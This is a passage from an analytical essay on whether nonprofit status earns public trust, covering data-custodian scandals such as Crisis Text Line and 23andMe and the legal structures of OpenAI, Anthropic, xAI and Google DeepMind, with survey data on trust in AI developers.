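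The paper also says that a breach can sometimes reverse the nonprofit's advantage, but its trust ratings do not show this. After each scandal, people trusted the nonprofit about as much as the company, or slightly more. So a nonprofit that misbehaves seems to lose most or all of its advantage without becoming less trusted than a company that did the same thing.

The scandal about paying for sex involved two nonprofits, one raising money for women in need and the other for the environment. Afterwards, people trusted the women's charity no more than the company, but still trusted the environmental charity slightly more than either. That difference was only just statistically significant, and the overall comparison of the three organisations narrowly missed significance. If the pattern is real, a custodian that advertises privacy would lose the most trust from a privacy scandal, and likewise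 an AI lab that advertises safety from reckless behaviour.

None of the three scandals involved data, and all of them were failures of integrity. The supplier experiment varied whether GlobalDress had won awards for its design and service, and this made no detectable difference to the nonprofit's extra loss of trust. But that tests whether a reputation for competence protects an organisation, not how people react to incompetence. A nonprofit that sold records after promising not to would resemble the organisations in these experiments fairly closely, but one that lost records to hackers would do so only if people regard poor security as a moral failing. Hornsey and colleagues think people might, because a charity's mission includes protecting the people it serves, but they leave the question to future research.

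The nearest evidence cited is a 2015 experiment by Sohn and Lariscy on a games company charged with tax evasion and with selling private information without permission. The results were mixed, with some sign that a good earlier reputation led to lower trust afterwards. The experiment only looked at a company, so it offers little evidence about the effect of legal form.

People also became much less willing to buy from GlobalDress after every scandal. The drop was larger for the nonprofit than for the company in the fraud experiment. In the other two experiments it was about the same for both, although people became especially reluctant to recommend the nonprofit to a friend.

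### Commercial partners and the suspicion of greed

A nonprofit or public body may lose trust by bringing in companies, even without a scandal. Critchley, Nicol and Otlowski tested this in 2015 with a phone survey of 1,701 Australians about biobanks, which store tissue and genetic data for research. *Data Sharing*, a summary by the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher, describes their ten scenarios. Eight combined a public or private biobank with different rules on outside access. The other two involved a public biobank that gave outsiders no access, and varied whether its funding was public or private.

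Australians trusted private biobanks less than public ones and were less willing to take part in their research. Trust in a public biobank also fell when private organisations could use its collection, but not when only other public researchers could. Trust was slightly lower with private funding, but the difference could have been due to chance. They seem to have cared more about who owned the biobank and who could use the samples than about who funded it. This suggests that a nonprofit could take a company's money without losing much trust if it kept control of its data.

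Surveys that ask directly about industry funding are less reassuring. *Genes, cells, and biobanks* cites a 2012 survey of 1,201 people in Alberta, Canada, in which 45.1 per cent had a great deal of trust in university-funded researchers. Only 19.5 per cent said the same of university researchers with industry funding, and 6 per cent said it of biobank research done by industry. As with the data-sharing surveys, asking directly about money probably led people to give it more weight than they would in an ordinary decision.

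Some donors leave over commercial involvement. *If you give them your little finger* reports focus groups with people who had withdrawn from HUNT, a Norwegian biobank. They considered commercial interest by far the most problematic of the forces they saw driving its research. They had joined to serve the common good and doubted that HUNT could protect it when dealing with companies. Donors who stayed might hold different views.

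Safeguards may restore some trust. In *Understanding public reactions to commercialization of biobanks and use of biobank resources*, Nicol, Critchley and colleagues (2016) drew on a national survey and a public consultation in Tasmania. They concluded that independent governance and openness about companies' involvement could counter the distrust. Most participants preferred a biobank with commercial involvement to no biobank.

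Elphinstone, Walshe and colleagues (2024), in *Commercialisation fears and preferred forms of governance*, tested further safeguards in an experiment. They described a national genetic repository to 1,117 Australians. Every version had public management, a right to withdraw, and a committee of internal and independent experts to control access. Other terms, such as access fees, royalties and penalties for misuse, varied at random. None of the added safeguards raised trust or willingness to donate. Among people who were not opposed to repositories in general, being told that the repository could ban offenders for misuse was associated with slightly less willingness to donate, perhaps because it reminded them that misuse could happen.

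The two results are compatible if public management and an independent committee had already provided most of the reassurance. Many people may also never read such terms. Elphinstone and colleagues dropped about 45 per cent of their initial 2,018 respondents, whose time on each page suggested that they had skipped the background information.

*To profit or not to profit* (Lee, Bolton and Winterich, 2017) reports seven studies of how people respond to for-profit social ventures, which pursue a cause and also make money for their owners. People took profit as a sign of greed when the mission was prominent, but otherwise being for-profit could make the organisation seem more competent, much as in Aaker and colleagues' experiments. Associations Now (2017), a magazine for association staff, said such ventures get neither the good reputation of a nonprofit nor that of a company.

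In The Conversation, the three researchers describe a study in which people gave 40 per cent less to a literacy organisation when they believed it was a for-profit social venture instead of a nonprofit. In another study, people received money to buy a decorative notepad, and nearly two out of three bought it from the nonprofit. When they learned that the nonprofit was known for excessive spending, most bought from the social venture instead. People seem to have used legal form to judge how much of their money would reach the cause when they had no better evidence.

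These findings are more relevant to an AI lab that combines a public mission with investors, as OpenAI has since its restructuring, than any comparison of a hospital with a technology company. They suggest that a public benefit corporation could lose trust by talking about its mission too much. But profit visibly reduces how much of a donor's money reaches a literacy campaign, whereas a chatbot company's profit doesn't reduce anything users hoped to pass on to others when they shared information with it. The experiments also compared organisations that had never changed their form, so they don't measure the sense of betrayal that a conversion might add.

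### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers answer text messages from people in distress. Its automatic first reply linked to terms that allowed it to share data, and it said it removed identifying details first. Its board had refused offers from insurers and others to buy the conversations, under the rule "No selling of data, period." In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, danah boyd (2022), a technology researcher and founding member of the board, describes how the data still ended up in a commercial product.

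The helpline still needed money, and its volunteers reported that their training was useful at work. The board let the founder start a for-profit company, Loris.ai, to sell training to businesses. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share of the company and the right to a seat on its board, and gave Loris controlled access to scrubbed conversations. Loris later sold software that helps customer service staff respond to a customer's mood. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris advertised that its AI drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages.

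The nonprofit could do all this without breaking the non-distribution constraint, because it could own shares in a company as long as it spent any dividends on its work. Some directors saw the stake as a way to make the helpline's finances safer, while boyd hoped that wider training would leave fewer people needing a crisis line. Neither motive involved private gain, which is all the constraint prohibits.

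Texters had little chance to object. They could send a codeword to have their data deleted, but volunteers were trained to explain this only if someone asked, and boyd knew that people in crisis do not read terms of service. In 2021 a former volunteer started a petition against making money from the conversations, and INTO reported that it had passed 250 signatures by the end of January 2022. By then the board had frozen the agreement but not ended it, because it had decided to deal with other staff concerns first.

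Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it three days later. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation that had supported the helpline's work with academic researchers, said that commercial use of the messages was unethical however carefully they had been anonymised. Crisis Text Line had defended itself by quoting EPIC's earlier description of it as "a model steward of personal data". The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reported EPIC's reply that it had based this praise on a discussion of policies for academic research and had not done a technical review.

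Trujillo (2025), the chief executive of Crisis Text Line, writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that Loris had no access to data after early 2020, that the helpline required Loris to return or delete the data it held, and that the helpline made no financial gain. Deleting the messages would not necessarily remove what Loris's software had already learned from them.

People kept using the helpline after the scandal. The BBC reported a total of more than 6.7 million conversations in early 2022, and Trujillo reported nearly 10 million about three years later. The helpline therefore handled more conversations per year over that period than it had on average before the scandal. These totals do not show that texters still trusted it, because someone in crisis may have nowhere else to turn and may never have heard of Loris.

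### 23andMe's move to a nonprofit

The genetic-testing company 23andMe went the other way, from commercial to nonprofit ownership. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, holding data on about 15 million customers. In its privacy statement, it had warned customers that their personal information might pass to a buyer in a bankruptcy, and had promised that the statement would still apply. Regeneron, a drug company, won an auction in May with a $256 million bid and promised to follow the existing privacy policy. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, then outbid Regeneron with $305 million through a nonprofit, the TTAM Research Institute.

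By early June, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia went to court, arguing that the company could not sell genetic data without each customer's explicit consent. TTAM promised to keep customers' right to delete their data, set up a privacy advisory board and, in any later bankruptcy, transfer the data only to a recipient that adopted its privacy policies. Most of the states settled, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah still objected when Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June. The sale closed in July.

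It is hard to say how much the nonprofit form helped. The states may have been responding to TTAM's specific promises, which a company could also have made, and most of the customers who deleted their data did so before they knew who would get it. Nonprofit status prevents Wojcicki from taking the institute's surplus, but the institute can still charge drug companies for research. The data also stayed with Wojcicki, who was running 23andMe in 2023 when hackers obtained information about 6.9 million people.

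### DeepMind and the Royal Free

In the DeepMind case, the custodian was the Royal Free, a public hospital trust in London. In 2015 it agreed to give DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought the year before, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to build and test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. After New Scientist revealed in 2016 how much data the agreement covered, DeepMind said it would never link the records to Google accounts, products or services. It also appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers to examine its health work and publish their findings.

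Almost none of the patients knew that DeepMind was using their records, so they had no say in it. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken the law, partly by not telling patients enough about how DeepMind would use their records. The regulator required changes but imposed no fine. It acted against the hospital instead of DeepMind because the hospital was legally responsible for the data. Andrew Prismall, a patient, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients, but the High Court dismissed the claim in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2024.

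In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the agreement, said this broke the promise to keep the records away from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data and that nothing would move to Google without their consent. The Royal Free signed a new contract with Google in 2019.

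The move also ended the review panel. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British business and that it would not suit a global one. The reviewers had published critical reports, including a 2018 warning about the power that Google's parent company might gain over health services. But DeepMind had created the panel voluntarily, and its members had no legal power to block the transfer or keep the panel going.

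## What the legal forms of AI labs bind them to

DeepMind could close its review panel because only its own promise kept the panel open. A company's legal form can bind it more tightly than a promise. The form determines who may take the profits, who appoints and removes the board, what duties the directors owe, and who can sue them if they fail in those duties. OpenAI has changed these arrangements twice since 2015, and Anthropic changed some of its own in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public.

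### OpenAI as a nonprofit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. It had no shareholders, and its certificate of incorporation prohibited running it for anyone's private gain. The sitting directors chose new ones, and every director had a duty to serve the charitable purpose of developing AI for the public's benefit. If they neglected that duty, Delaware's attorney general could sue them, and so could California's, because OpenAI worked and held its assets there. Donors and members of the public generally could not.

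The non-distribution constraint still allowed OpenAI to pay its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, because a nonprofit may pay what the work is worth. But he owned no share of OpenAI that he could have sold if its technology had become valuable.

The nonprofit form made it hard to raise money. The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations and had no shares to sell. Training large models was coming to cost far more than that.

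### How much the profit cap restrained

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money and give employees a stake. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company. Only a minority of them could hold a stake in it, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors, and any returns above the limits belonged to the nonprofit. Investors had to accept that the mission came before profit, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

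An investor who put in $1 billion with a 100-times limit could receive at most $100 billion. If the terms gave that investor a tenth of all profits, the investor would get ten cents of every dollar until the company had paid out $1 trillion, and nothing after that. Until then, the investor would gain as much from each extra dollar as an ordinary shareholder with the same stake. Under the non-distribution constraint, an investor's share is zero from the first dollar. In the inequality for misuse, sV > pL, a nonprofit therefore keeps s low at every level of profit, while the cap lowers investors' s only beyond a level that hardly any company has reached.

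The cap has more effect on gambles for an enormous success. Suppose the same investor expects to receive $50 billion, and a reckless product launch would add a 1 per cent chance of receiving $1 trillion. Without a cap, that chance is worth an extra $9.5 billion on average. With the investor's return capped at $100 billion, it is worth only $0.5 billion. OpenAI had this kind of outcome in mind, since it thought advanced AI might create more wealth than any company had before. The cap has almost no effect on everyday commercial decisions, such as whether to put advertisements in a chatbot.

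OpenAI could also loosen the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would become about 200 times after four years and more than 600 times after ten.

### The board's attempt to remove Sam Altman

Because the cap was so high, most of the restraint on OpenAI had to come from the nonprofit's control of the company. The board used that control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. It did not need permission from Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

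After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recounts that Altman was back after four days and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Of the four who had voted for the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

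OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision. They reinstated him because the company would otherwise have lost nearly all its staff. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their holdings in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On this reading, the capped-profit company had created a large group of people with a financial interest in its growth, who proved more powerful than the nonprofit that was supposed to control the company.

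But the employees may have had reasons other than profit. The board never told them in any detail what Altman had done, and many were loyal to him. The independent review that OpenAI commissioned afterwards found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or finances. A nonprofit with no investors might also have faced a revolt for dismissing a popular leader without explaining why. The episode is good evidence that the right to appoint and remove managers gives a board less control when the staff can leave together, but weaker evidence that profit motivated the employees.

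### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it planned to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares in the new company, at a price set with the help of independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own staff and spend its wealth on charitable work in areas such as health, education and science.

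OpenAI said it wanted to restructure because it needed more capital than it had ever imagined, and investors putting in such sums wanted conventional shares and a simpler structure. Its funding agreements support this. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that led a much larger round the following spring, could sharply reduce the size of that round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. But OpenAI had agreed to these terms, so it was partly responsible for the pressure to convert.

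In April 2025 more than 30 people, including former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, argued that no payment could serve the charity's purpose as well as control over the development of a technology as powerful as OpenAI expected to build. The nonprofit existed to ensure that advanced AI benefited everyone, and the letter argued that a large budget for hospitals and schools would not replace the power to decide how OpenAI built and released it. The letter also objected to removing the profit cap and the attorneys general's power to hold the people in charge to the mission.

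OpenAI's argument about capital does not really answer this objection. OpenAI may have been unable to keep up with its rivals without ordinary shares, but a charity is not obliged to keep up with them. The argument also depends on the claim that humanity is better off if OpenAI is among the leaders than if it stays small and fully bound by its original terms. Its managers clearly believed that, but they also had an interest in believing it, and charity law usually leaves such judgments to people with nothing to gain.

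On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company would still become a PBC and remove the cap on profits. OpenAI said a cap had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong competitors. A week later, a second *Not For Private Gain* letter argued that the change of plan was smaller than it seemed. The nonprofit had managed the company and could direct it to put the mission first, but under the new structure it might do little more than appoint directors, who would have to take shareholders' returns into account.

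### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

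In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to all profit above the investors' caps. Under the old terms, once all investors had reached their caps, it would have received all of the next $100 in profit. With 26 per cent of the shares, it receives $26, plus whatever the warrant adds. The Foundation probably does better than before if OpenAI does fairly well but returns stay below the caps, because it no longer has to wait for investors to collect their capped returns. It gets less if OpenAI succeeds on the scale the caps were designed for.

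The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Neither attorney general went to court to stop the restructuring, but both obtained commitments first, Delaware's Kathy Jennings in a statement of no objection and California's Rob Bonta in a memorandum of understanding. The main ones were:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
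- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require the company to reduce risks, and can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- The company must have a majority of independent directors and give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

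The rule on safety is stricter than the ordinary duty of a PBC's directors, who would have to consider shareholders' returns when deciding on a costly delay. But the rule works only if people recognise that a question is about safety. A decision to train a chatbot to keep people talking longer might count as a product decision, and then the directors could consider shareholders' returns.

The Foundation's control of the company also means less if the same people run both. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Those directors were supervising themselves, and a requirement for two outsiders does little to change that. If the directors fail, the attorneys general can still act, because the Foundation remains a charity and OpenAI made its commitments to their offices.

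The Foundation's directors cannot personally keep the returns on its shares. But nearly all the money it can spend on curing diseases depends on the company's value, so they may want profits almost as much as an owner would.

By June 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and the company had confidentially filed initial paperwork for a public offering (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It had not decided when to go ahead. An offering would add shareholders whose returns the directors must consider, though the Foundation could keep its right to appoint the board.

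### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued as a donor to enforce its original purpose. He argued that OpenAI had taken donations for a charity and used them to build a business, and he asked the court to remove Altman from the leadership and undo the conversion. In March 2025 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in northern California, refused to block the restructuring while the case was pending. The case went to a jury in the spring of 2026.

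The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. O'Brien described the verdict as clearing an obstacle to a public offering. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a legal promise to its donors, because a claim filed too late fails regardless of its merits.

Unlike most donors, Musk had the money for years of litigation and owned a competing AI company. If he could not get a ruling on the question, a donor who gave $100 is unlikely to get one. The theory of contract failure assumes that a nonprofit's promise is hard to take back. Only the two attorneys general managed to hold OpenAI to any part of its promise, and they did so by bargaining, without a judge deciding what the promise had required.

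### Who can enforce a PBC's duty

Delaware law does not rank the interests that a PBC's directors must balance. A court will normally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and reached a result that some person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who release a profitable but risky model can probably satisfy that test by recording that they considered the risks.

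The duty does more to protect directors who turn money down. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above the company's estimated value that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have weighed the effect on the public and either refused or accepted the offer.

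Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the interests they are supposed to weigh. The shareholders suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Other people whose interests are at stake cannot sue unless they also own shares. A chatbot user whose conversations the company has exploited therefore has no claim under this duty, although privacy or consumer law might provide one.

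Anthropic's listing made the shareholding threshold for bringing a case much easier to meet. At the offer price of $83 a share, 2 per cent of the company was worth roughly $28 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A wealthy campaigner or a charity could now buy enough to sue, but would still have to persuade a court to overrule the directors' judgment, and most shareholders have no financial reason to help.

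A public benefit corporation can also give up that status fairly easily. Since 2020, Delaware has required only that the board propose the change and that holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the company sets a higher threshold for itself. The company does not need an attorney general's consent or have to give any assets to a charity, whereas a nonprofit converting to an ordinary company faces both obstacles, as OpenAI found.

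### Anthropic and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has never been a nonprofit or capped its investors' profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, gives its stated public benefit as building and looking after advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Because a public benefit corporation's duty is hard to enforce, Anthropic added a body that could influence the choice of directors.

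Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. They elect directors through a single special share, which they cannot sell and which pays them nothing. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it planned to expand this power in stages until the trust elected a majority of the board. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

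In the autumn of 2026, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired Anthropic's trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' careers lend some support to his view.

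Before the public offering, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been vacant since May. Common shareholders elected two directors, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela. Investors with preferred shares elected one. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), notes that the chief executive breaks ties. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three in early October, Dario Amodei's casting vote would have decided the matter. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat.

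Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A new special share gives a company owned jointly by the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic sells to others. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic told investors that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

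Accounts differ on how many of the new board's seven directors the trust elects. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on an early copy of the filing, says the trust elects four and the shareholders elect three. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from The Wall Street Journal, also gives the trust four seats. Ortutay, writing three days before the listing, reported that the trust elects only three directors on its own. The trust nominates a fourth, but Anthropic cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

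The accounts are compatible if the fourth director counts as one of the trust's but needs the founders' approval. Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board, which allows for such an exception. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies in which one shareholder or group holds most of the votes, including Anthropic.

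If Ortutay's more detailed account is right, the public offering weakened the trust. Suppose the trust's three directors want to delay a model and the three elected by the founders' votes want to release it. The seventh director, whom both sides had to accept, decides. If the trust loses the vote, it can't replace that director without the committee's consent. The founders are in a similar position, so neither side has a sure majority. Gadinis concluded that the trust can hold Anthropic to its mission only up to a point.

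The trust has little other power over decisions. According to Bilanz, it can stop some company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no role in daily management or in setting strategy. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and loops presumes this is so the trust can act through its directors. A trust that works this way needs directors who will resist management when necessary, and it can only judge their willingness to do so when it appoints them.

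In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. After reading the 2026 filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold another class of shares, with votes on only a few matters. If the founders and employees can remove the trust's safeguard together, it protects the public better from outside investors than from Anthropic itself.

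The special share held by Anthropic's founders lapses if their joint company has fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use their votes, those votes follow the public shareholders' votes, which would give investors more influence.

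Outsiders cannot easily check any of this against the trust's own rules. As of early October, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops argued that Anthropic should publish both. The public also cannot enforce the rules. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who worked on the trust's design, wrote in 2023 that Anthropic could enforce the trust's terms, as could shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. No attorney general has the role in Anthropic's structure that Delaware's and California's have in OpenAI's.

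The co-founders, who have most of the votes, can also profit. Each held about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A decision that raised the share price by 10 per cent would make each of them about $2 billion richer. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, which would considerably reduce their personal interest but still leave each with $400 million of that gain.

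Anthropic put about 5 per cent of the company into a Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but they carry no votes except where the law requires them. The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger stake in OpenAI and the right to appoint its board. On paper, OpenAI's structure therefore keeps more features of a nonprofit than Anthropic's does. But Anthropic's trustees are more detached financially, because neither they nor the trust gains when the share price rises.

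### xAI and Google DeepMind

Musk's AI company, xAI, registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was already suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public purpose. No regulator had to approve xAI's change and no charity received compensation, because a benefit corporation's owners could take its profits all along.

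SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Musk keeps control through shares with extra votes, which *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026) compares with those Alphabet's founders used to fund long-term projects. Such shares don't require the person in control to consider the public, so they can protect an unsafe project from impatient investors as well as they can protect an unprofitable safety project.

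Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. Its profits belong to Alphabet's shareholders, and Alphabet's founders hold a majority of the votes that elect the board. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking more independence after Google bought the company in 2014, and at one point proposed a legal structure that nonprofits use. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind can still adopt safety policies, and Alphabet's directors can approve spending on them, but the company's legal form gives no outsider the right to require either.

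### Which forms keep the ban on taking profits

Contract failure theory predicts that people will trust an organisation more if it is banned from distributing profits to those who control it. Of the legal forms that AI labs have used, only OpenAI's original nonprofit applied this ban to the whole organisation.

| Lab and form | Who may take profits | Who appoints the board | What directors owe | Who can enforce it | Does the ban remain? |
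|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, nonprofit (2015) | Nobody | Sitting directors | Loyalty to the charitable purpose | Attorneys general | Yes |
| OpenAI, capped-profit company (2019) | Investors and employees up to a limit, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's directors | Mission before profit | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit | In part: most directors could hold no stake, but investors could profit |
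| OpenAI, PBC (2025) | Shareholders, without limit | The OpenAI Foundation | A balance, but only the mission on safety and security | Attorneys general; shareholders with a large enough stake | Only inside the Foundation |
| Anthropic, PBC (after November 2026 listing) | Shareholders, without limit | Trust and founders, three directors each; the seventh needs both | A balance | Shareholders with a large enough stake | No, though trustees have no financial interest |
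| xAI, part of SpaceX (2026) | Shareholders, without limit | Musk, through shares with extra votes | Loyalty to the company and its shareholders | Shareholders | No |
| Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, without limit | Alphabet's shareholders, with a majority of votes held by its founders | Loyalty to the company and its shareholders | Shareholders | No |

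## Whether people trust AI developers more because of their legal form

A survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018 found no extra trust in nonprofit AI labs, though it should have been easiest to find then, while OpenAI was still a nonprofit. OpenAI announced its profit cap nine months later. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports how much confidence people had in various organisations to develop AI in the best interests of the public, from 0 for none to 3 for a great deal. Each person rated five organisations chosen at random from a list of 15. The average score was 1.44 for both "a non-profit AI research organization (e.g., OpenAI)" and "tech companies".

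Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine learning researchers a similar question in September and October 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the cap. They contacted 3,030 people who had papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. The table gives average scores from both surveys and OpenAI's lead over each of the others. The ± figures are approximate 95 per cent margins, calculated by combining the published standard errors.

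| Organisation | Public, 2018 | Nonprofit's lead | Researchers, 2019 | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (for the public, a nonprofit such as OpenAI) | 1.44 | | 1.50 | |
| Tech companies in general | 1.44 | 0.00 ± 0.08 | not asked | |
| Microsoft | 1.40 | 0.04 ± 0.10 | 1.43 | 0.07 ± 0.21 |
| DeepMind | not asked | | 1.37 | 0.13 ± 0.24 |
| Google | 1.34 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 1.35 | 0.15 ± 0.21 |
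| Amazon | 1.33 | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.62 ± 0.20 |
| Apple | 1.29 | 0.15 ± 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.45 ± 0.21 |
| Facebook | 0.85 | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.92 ± 0.20 |
| University researchers | 1.56 | −0.12 ± 0.08 | not asked | |
| Scientific associations | not asked | | 2.12 | −0.62 ± 0.20 |

### What the public made of a nonprofit lab

People did trust the nonprofit more than some individual companies. Its lead was large over Facebook, small but probably real over Amazon and Apple, and right at the edge of the margin of error over Google. But "tech companies" as a category led the same firms by the same amounts, so the nonprofit's lead over them may have nothing to do with profit. People seem to judge a named company more harshly than companies in general. Facebook was also a special case, because Mark Zuckerberg had testified to Congress about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal two months earlier.

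The comparison between the two broad categories is therefore the fairest one, and it suggests that any nonprofit premium is small. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, the nonprofit's lead would be less than 3 per cent of the scale. In the supplier experiment, being a nonprofit gave the fictional online shop GlobalDress a lead of about 16 per cent of the scale before the scandal. But that shop gave its profits to charity, whereas a nonprofit AI lab has no obvious recipient for its surplus.

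If anything, the survey's format should have helped the nonprofit, because people in the data-sharing studies expressed stronger preferences when they could see several kinds of organisation side by side. Zhang and Dafoe showed all five organisations in one grid, and about 93 per cent of the people who rated the nonprofit would also have seen at least one company.

Other scores in the survey are also hard to explain by the absence of profit. The US military scored 1.56, as high as university researchers, while the civilian government scored only 1.16, though neither has owners who could take a surplus. University researchers scored higher than the nonprofit lab even though most American universities are public or nonprofit, so the word "university" probably added some trust by itself.

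However, the survey did not isolate the effect of legal form, because respondents were not randomly assigned to see OpenAI described as a nonprofit or as a company. As a research organisation, OpenAI also did different work from a phone maker or an online shop. Few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI in 2018, and respondents saw a short explanation only if they moved the mouse over its name. The explanation described a nonprofit that sought to develop safe AI, but it also mentioned backing from tech investors, which could have made OpenAI sound like another tech company.

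### What researchers made of the capped-profit company

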